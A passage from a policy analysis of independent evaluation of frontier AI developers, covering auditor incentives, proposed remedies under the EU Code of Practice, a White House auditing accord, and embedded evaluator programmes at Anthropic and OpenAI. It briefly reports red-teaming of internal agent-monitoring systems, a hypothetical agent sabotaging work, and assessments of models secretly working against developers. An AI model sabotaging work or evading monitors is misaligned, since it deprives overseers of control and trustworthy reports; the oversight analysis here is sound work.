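Financial audit also has protections that AI evaluation lacks. Brundage and colleagues mention mandatory audits, standardised terms and regulatory oversight, which partly offset the pressure to please the client. In the United States, an independent committee of a listed company's board must hire the auditor, so the managers whose work is audited don't choose the auditor. Even so, Brundage and colleagues conclude that financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, and describe auditing before the 2008 financial crisis as rubber-stamping. The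 survival of client-paid audit shows that it is useful enough to keep, but it may still be biased.

Legal liability should deter evaluators from softening their findings, but they can't pay more than they have. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR has between 21 and 50 employees and Apollo Research 15 to 20. A €10 million claim would close either one, so a €100 million claim would add little deterrence. Insurance would protect victims better, but it could weaken the deterrent unless the insurer checked the evaluator's work or raised its premium after a mistake.

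A better argument for client choice is that a developer will probably tell more to an evaluator it knows and trusts than to a stranger chosen by lottery. Anthropic, for example, asked METR to comment on a report about the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models, though no law required it to, and METR reviewed the company's methods and evidence. An assigned evaluator might get only the information the law requires and spend its first two weeks asking for documents.

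A long relationship between evaluator and developer also has advantages. An evaluator that has tested a developer's last three models knows which tools bring out the models' full abilities and can compare new results with old ones. This experience mattered less in Gujarat because any competent laboratory could take a water sample.

Evaluators could also become less dependent on developers as they find other customers. Soder and Oueslati cite a forecast that the wider AI assurance market will be worth $276 billion a year by 2030. Most of that money would presumably pay for checking products, not for testing the most capable models for systemic risks. Still, an evaluator that also tested chatbots for banks could more easily afford to lose a developer as a client.

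All these arguments seem strongest when outsiders can judge the quality of the work and when losing one client wouldn't ruin the evaluator. Neither condition reliably holds for model evaluation today, so there is a good case for changing at least some of the incentives.

### Remedies

The AI Act doesn't say who must do a developer's own tests, so the Commission can't use the Act to impose an evaluator for those tests. A revised Code of Practice could contain almost any arrangement, but it would apply only to companies that sign it.

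| Remedy | Under the Act as it stands | In a revised Code |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Possible for tests the Commission orders, if it draws from a list of suitable experts | Signatories could agree to accept an evaluator drawn by lot |
| Pooled fees | No power to charge developers a levy for outside tests | Signatories could agree to pay into a fund |
| Approved list | The AI Office can give advice but can't ban other evaluators | Signatories could agree to hire from the list |
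| Rotation | No rule for evaluators that developers hire | Could set a maximum number of tests or years |
| Re-checks | Possible under Article 92, with reasons for each request | Signatories could agree to random checks |
| Disclosure of refused or abandoned engagements | The AI Office can ask for the records | Could be a standard part of the Model Report |

**Random assignment** stops a developer from choosing its auditor and removes much of the auditor's incentive to please the developer in the hope of repeat work. Each risk would need a separate lottery. If six teams were qualified to test for cyber offence, but two were busy and one worked for a rival developer, only three would be left. The draw would still be worthwhile, but the developer could quite easily learn the habits of three teams.

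One compromise would be for the AI Office to draw three teams and let the developer reject one, giving reasons. This would protect a developer with a real worry about its secrets. Letting the developer nominate three teams and then drawing one of them would be much weaker, because the developer could nominate the three most lenient.

Pooled fees would stop a developer from paying an auditor more for a favourable report or too little for a proper test. The cost looks manageable. If the Code led to 120 outside tests a year at €250,000 each, the fund would need €30 million a year, or €3 million from each of ten developers. Brundage and colleagues also think that even a small levy could pay for many more evaluators.

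If the developers ran the fund through an industry body, they would still collectively be the evaluators' client. The AI Office or an independent trustee would be a better choice, though evaluators paid by the Office might become reluctant to criticise it. The fund would also have to pay enough for thorough testing, because models can easily pass a cheap test.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay, since an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. Business customers in sensitive industries could also pay. Insurers seem well suited to ordinary losses, such as those from a faulty product, but are less suited to systemic risk. An insurer whose policy pays out at most €100 million loses the same amount whether the damage is €100 million or €10 billion, so it has no financial reason to investigate how far the damage could exceed that limit. Brundage and colleagues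 don't recommend a particular payment model, because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform.

**An approved list** would help a developer avoid incompetent evaluators, but Gujarat's auditors were all on such a list. It does little about payment, scope or repeat work. Its main use may be to make the other remedies possible, since assigning evaluators at random requires first deciding who is eligible. The AI Office's proposed scores could be used to decide that.

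**Rotation** reduces what an evaluator can lose by being honest. In the calculation above, a rule that ended the relationship after one more year would cut the expected loss from honesty to €150,000, the same as the expected cost of softening. But a reputation for leniency can attract other clients, which may be one reason Gujarat's three-year limit wasn't enough. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported rotation when Congress reformed financial auditing in 2002, but Congress left it out. The EU requires listed companies to change their audit firm, normally after ten years.

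There are so few AI evaluators that a strict limit on how long one can audit the same developer could force the developer to replace the best team with a worse one. It would make more sense to rotate the individuals who lead the work first, and to rotate organisations once there are more evaluators.

Re-checks look like the most valuable remedy because they produce evidence of how bad the problem is. Repeating one in ten of the 120 tests would mean 12 re-checks a year, which one team could do at 20 working days each. Even the small AI Office might therefore manage it with a contractor.

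Random checks would be harder to justify under the law, because the Office must give reasons for each request to test a model, and random selection is a weak reason. The Code is a better place for them, since signatories could accept them in advance. Signatories would also have to keep the tested version of the model available so that the second team could test the same one.

AI evaluations are easier to re-check than pollution audits, because an evaluator can save every prompt and reply for someone else to score again years later, while past emissions can't be measured again. The Code requires only five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which is enough to spot obvious problems but not to recalculate a result. A complete record, open to the Office, would make re-checking much cheaper. It wouldn't reveal tests that the evaluator should have run but didn't,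 so some evaluations would still need to be repeated in full.

**Disclosure of refused or abandoned engagements** is meant to deter developers from shopping around for a favourable evaluator. Suppose a developer approaches four evaluators. One declines because the developer offers only three days, another starts work and leaves after a dispute about its methods, and the developer rejects a third for wanting too much freedom to publish. The fourth accepts all the developer's terms and writes a positive report. The developer must explain in its Model Report why it chose the fourth, but the Code doesn't expressly require it to list the other three.

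This would be easy to add, and American listed companies already have to announce a change of auditor and describe recent disagreements with the old one. The evaluator that left should be able to send its own account to the AI Office, since the developer may describe the split as amicable. Some innocent refusals would look suspicious, but that seems a minor drawback, especially if the details go only to the Office and the public sees just the number.

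The AI Office could ask for this information now and press for random re-checks in the next version of the Code. Random assignment and pooled fees would probably do more in the long run, but they need a larger supply of evaluators and much more goodwill from developers. It would help to try them first on a single risk and leave some tests under the current rules for comparison, just as the Gujarat study left half of the factories in the old system.

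### The auditors that six US companies have promised to hire

On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed an accord with the White House that includes outside checks on their safety controls. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way of enforcing it.

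Deadlines followed on 3 December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December. They must also have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. The pledges are still voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

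The accord lets the company choose its auditor, as the Code of Practice does, but has fewer rules about who qualifies. The Code at least requires relevant expertise and rules out financial dependence. Desai complains that the accord doesn't define who can do the assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. The criticism is correct, although Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements.

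| | White House accord | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the outsider does | Assesses whether safety controls work | Tests a model for each systemic risk |
| When | Hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing | Normally before a model's release |
| Exemptions | None needed, since the promise is voluntary and loosely worded | Similarly safe models and failed searches |
| Who reviews the findings | An independent committee of the board | The developer, then the AI Office |
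| If the company doesn't comply | No announced penalty | It may struggle to show that it meets the AI Act |

The accord could still be broader than the Code in one respect, because an auditor of safety controls can look at how a company behaves, including whether staff act on warnings, while the Code's evaluators mainly look at the model. The accord also covers Meta, which hasn't signed the Code.

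The companies had only four weeks to find an auditor, and all six were looking at once. They also have to hire the auditor a month before their minimum standards are due. If the auditor helps write those standards, it will later be checking its own work, which is one of the conflicts Desai warns about. The companies could avoid this by finishing the standards first and asking the auditor to check only whether the companies follow them.

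The board committee is more promising. If it hired the auditor, set the fee and received the report before the managers did, the people being audited would have less influence over the result. The committee's only role under the published commitments is to review compliance, but any of the six companies could give it these additional duties without waiting for the White House.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed both the accord and the whole Code, and might want to use the same organisation for both. That would save time, and an auditor that knew the company's controls could design better tests of its models. But an auditor with two contracts would have more income to lose. If the contracts together made up most of its income, it would be hard to argue that the auditor was financially independent of the developer, as the Code requires.

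## What evaluators may see and publish inside AI companies

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, so it could probably survive losing any one developer's goodwill. But it can't test a company's unreleased model, read its records or publish what it found there unless the company agrees.

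When the AI Office orders a test, the law can force a developer to provide access. Everyone else gets what their contract gives them.

### What each kind of access can show

| The evaluator can | What this can show | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Send prompts to the public model | That the model can do something dangerous, if it succeeds | Whether a failure is due to the model, the filters or poor prompting |
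| Use a version without safeguards and read its chains of thought | Roughly what the model can do when nothing holds it back, and whether it writes about cheating | Whether the model writes down all its reasoning |
| Test unreleased models and checkpoints (copies saved during training) | When a dangerous habit appeared, and what the company's staff may already be using | Whether the staff use the model carefully |
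| Read training data, usage logs and incident records | How the model behaves in real work, and whether training rewarded bad behaviour | Whether the records are complete |
| Interview staff | Why the company made a decision, and which records to ask for next | Whether the account is true, if no record supports it |

METR's recent work shows what the later rows add. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at OpenAI, conducted with a colleague from Redwood Research, also revealed some. Someone questioning a public chatbot probably could not have found these weaknesses.

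The amount of access matters too. Suppose an agent sabotages its work in one of every 50,000 sessions inside the company. An evaluator who reads 10,000 randomly chosen sessions has an 18% chance of finding at least one case, and would need to read about 150,000 to have a 95% chance. If the developer chooses the sessions, the evaluator might find no cases even after reading 150,000.

Brundage and colleagues call their four grades for audits AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

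- **AAL-1** was the best that anyone had done when they wrote in January 2026. The auditor can mainly describe a particular system. They recommend this level as a baseline for all the most advanced AI.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, and the auditor looks at the company as a whole. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
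- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** aren't yet feasible, so no auditor can promise that a developer hasn't fooled it.

An AAL-2 auditor could catch a company whose records contradict its claims, but might miss one that had prepared false records.

### METR's work at Anthropic

Anthropic has gone furthest in opening itself to outsiders. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment and a place to work, and Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish. It can't veto their reports.

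Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is big enough to meet the second condition easily. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, which gives Accenture a reason to protect the partnership. It also acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

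#### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR's most revealing work at Anthropic so far examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

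METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

Most of this work took place before Anthropic announced the employee-like access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests but gave METR more than METR had expected. METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's own test scores for them.

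The access still let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had written privately. The risk report Anthropic published in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. METR also read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from one of the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

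Both versions could be literally true, and an outsider who saw only the public one would have had no reason to object. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned of this finding on 5 November, almost four months later.

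#### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, and say whether the findings depended on it. The report includes a table of what METR could and couldn't discuss.

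Readers can see one important measurement, based on Anthropic's version of a public index of AI capabilities. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. But the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR does the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. From these numbers alone, a reader could reasonably believe that the pace of progress had barely increased or that it had almost tripled. METR concluded that the pace had about doubled, partly because of evidence that readers can't check.

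Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is sensible and partly about safety, since rivals could use details of successful training methods to speed up their own work. However, a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing. METR saw the evidence and could have objected, but the public has to trust METR.

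Redactions were lighter in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This may be because a company's rate of progress is probably more valuable to competitors than a description of its agents' misbehaviour.

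#### Was METR independent?

METR publicly contradicted Anthropic three weeks after the company announced the closer relationship. It had also done so earlier, in May, when METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and pointed out that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic responded to months of criticism by giving METR more access, which suggests that evaluators didn't have to be lenient to be invited back.

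Despite its criticism, METR agreed in both reviews that the risk was low, which is presumably the conclusion Anthropic cares about most. Anthropic also had little reason to object to the finding about faster progress, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already named the trend as his first concern in September. Nobody knows yet what would happen if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release.

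Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and that Anthropic can take away any power it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. In financial auditing, an accountant with a close personal relationship to a client would have to step aside.

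Gyges is right that Anthropic holds the power. It can dismiss embedded evaluators, whereas a bank can't dismiss the supervisors Amodei compared them to, and METR can't make Anthropic act on what it finds. But Gyges wrote before the November reports, and the conclusion that METR can't be a meaningful check now looks too strong, because METR corrected a misleading impression that nobody outside the company could have corrected.

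### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The programme that followed in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI has made agreements with four organisations, each for a limited task. The table draws on their announcements and on the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

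| Assessor | Main question | Time and access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developer, and would its safeguards notice? | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems |
| METR | Did OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) cause bad behaviour that its own tests missed? | Checkpoints, test results and monitoring records from that run |
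| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating? | Six weeks from early December, with a few models, their unedited chains of thought and selected internal tests |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal about problems in training? | Researchers inside OpenAI using Goodfire's own tools |

METR can set its own priorities within the agreed training run, and has a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitoring as well.

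Transluce has been unusually open about its contract. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce states that it takes no payment, while OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce writes that the access isn't comparable to an employee's.

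Goodfire is harder to call independent. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but that is different from checking OpenAI's claims on behalf of the public.

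#### Limits on publishing

The assessors publish their own reports, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lets the company redact confidential information and request delays, among other restrictions.

Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI only uses internally, which are the models outsiders know least about. If it found that one of these models deceived its users, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete report, but it couldn't tell the public.

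**Conversations with staff.** Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks, but OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find it in the logs, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but it also weakens one of the main benefits of evaluating from inside a company.

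OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. This protection is valuable, but OpenAI can still redact the evidence behind a finding if it is confidential, and a company can easily dismiss a serious accusation when readers can't see the evidence.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that OpenAI's limits on access during Apollo's pilot could leave Apollo unable to say whether OpenAI's models might act against users, or whether the safeguards would detect it. An inconclusive report would still be worth publishing, but people might remember only that Apollo spent four months inside OpenAI and didn't find a serious problem.

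Developers have good reasons to be careful, because every evaluator with access to secrets is another organisation that can leak them. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises, or having an AI summarise it for the rest. AI summaries need caution if the company supplies the AI.

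Of the assurance levels, METR's access at Anthropic probably comes closest to AAL-2. But its November assessment covered one question, whereas an AAL-2 audit would also cover how the whole company manages risk. Transluce's six-week pilot seems nearer to AAL-1, though with some unusually good access. Several such projects could cover more of a company if someone combined the results.

### What the standards ask for

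The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation. Adan and colleagues summarise them. The evaluator needs:

- technical access, which means at least being able to send the model any questions it likes, and ideally being able to study its internal workings
- enough computing power to explore and repeat tests
- enough time for a thorough assessment
- control over the scope, the methods and how it presents the results.

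AEF-1 also calls for evaluators to be open about their methods. Transluce will use the standard to document its conditions at OpenAI. That should help readers, but it doesn't remove the restrictions. The ban on publishing about unreleased models is hard to reconcile with full control over the presentation of results.

The forum's separate letter on embedded evaluators adds conditions on ownership, outside business and pay. But a nonprofit evaluator could meet all of them and the AI company could still remove it from its offices the day after a disagreement.

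Apollo Research puts most weight on telling readers about the limits on its work. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions of its work "meta-transparency" and describes OpenAI's agreement to this as an essential part of the pilot. This is more realistic than insisting on complete freedom, because few developers would let outsiders in on those terms. However, even if the limits are described well, the public may still not learn what the evaluator was prevented from finding out.

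Adan and colleagues use a stricter standard. They ask whether an evaluator can choose what to test without the developer's approval, publish without restriction, continue from one model to the next, and be as tough as necessary without risking its access. None of the arrangements at Anthropic or OpenAI meets this standard. An evaluation could satisfy AEF-1 and still not meet it, because AEF-1 applies to a single evaluation and doesn't cover whether the developer will allow the next one.

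Researchers also disagree about who needs to see the evidence. Brundage and colleagues think auditors can study secret information and publish conclusions that others can rely on, as financial auditors do. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that this is premature, because accountants check clear claims using established rules, while there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to escape human control. If experts can't debate the evidence in public, they can't develop those methods, and safety ends up depending on the private judgement of a few people.

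Cotra's argument is persuasive for loss of control, where METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence and more readers might have helped. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, where publishing the evidence could be dangerous.

### The questions for January

The AI Office has put many of these problems on the agenda for its January 2027 workshop. The European Commission asks what embedded evaluators should have access to, and suggests internal-only models, training data, usage logs, monitoring systems, incident records and advance notice of new training methods. It also asks how long the access should last and how to settle disputes about its scope. Other questions cover what evaluators should be free to publish, when a developer may redact or delay a report, and how the report should show what is missing.

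The call cites a white paper from GovAI, a research organisation, as an example of the embedded approach. METR is an obvious candidate to contribute, but it already gives the AI Office technical assistance, so the Office would be taking advice on evaluators' rights from an organisation it works with.

Under current contracts, Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and METR disclosed whether its conclusions depended on redacted evidence. Both practices require little from developers, so the Office could reasonably recommend them for every embedded evaluation.

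Delays in publishing evaluators' reports need a firm limit, because a report that arrives after the developer has replaced the model is of little use to customers. The Code of Practice's usual limit of 30 business days covers researchers who test a model after release, but not embedded evaluators. METR published its assessment a week after finishing work at Anthropic, so redaction doesn't have to take long.

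The Office could also ask for the unredacted report. OpenAI's board committee will get Transluce's complete findings, and Brundage and colleagues recommend giving regulators full reports in some cases. An official who saw what Anthropic removed from METR's assessment could judge whether the redactions protected real secrets, without revealing those secrets to competitors. Evaluators' confidentiality agreements would need an exception for sharing the full report with the Office.

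This would be most useful for models that developers haven't released. The Office's right to demand access to those models is doubtful, but embedded evaluators may be using them every day. If their contracts stop them from telling the Office what they find, a company could use a dangerous model internally for months while the only independent people who know about it can't report it.
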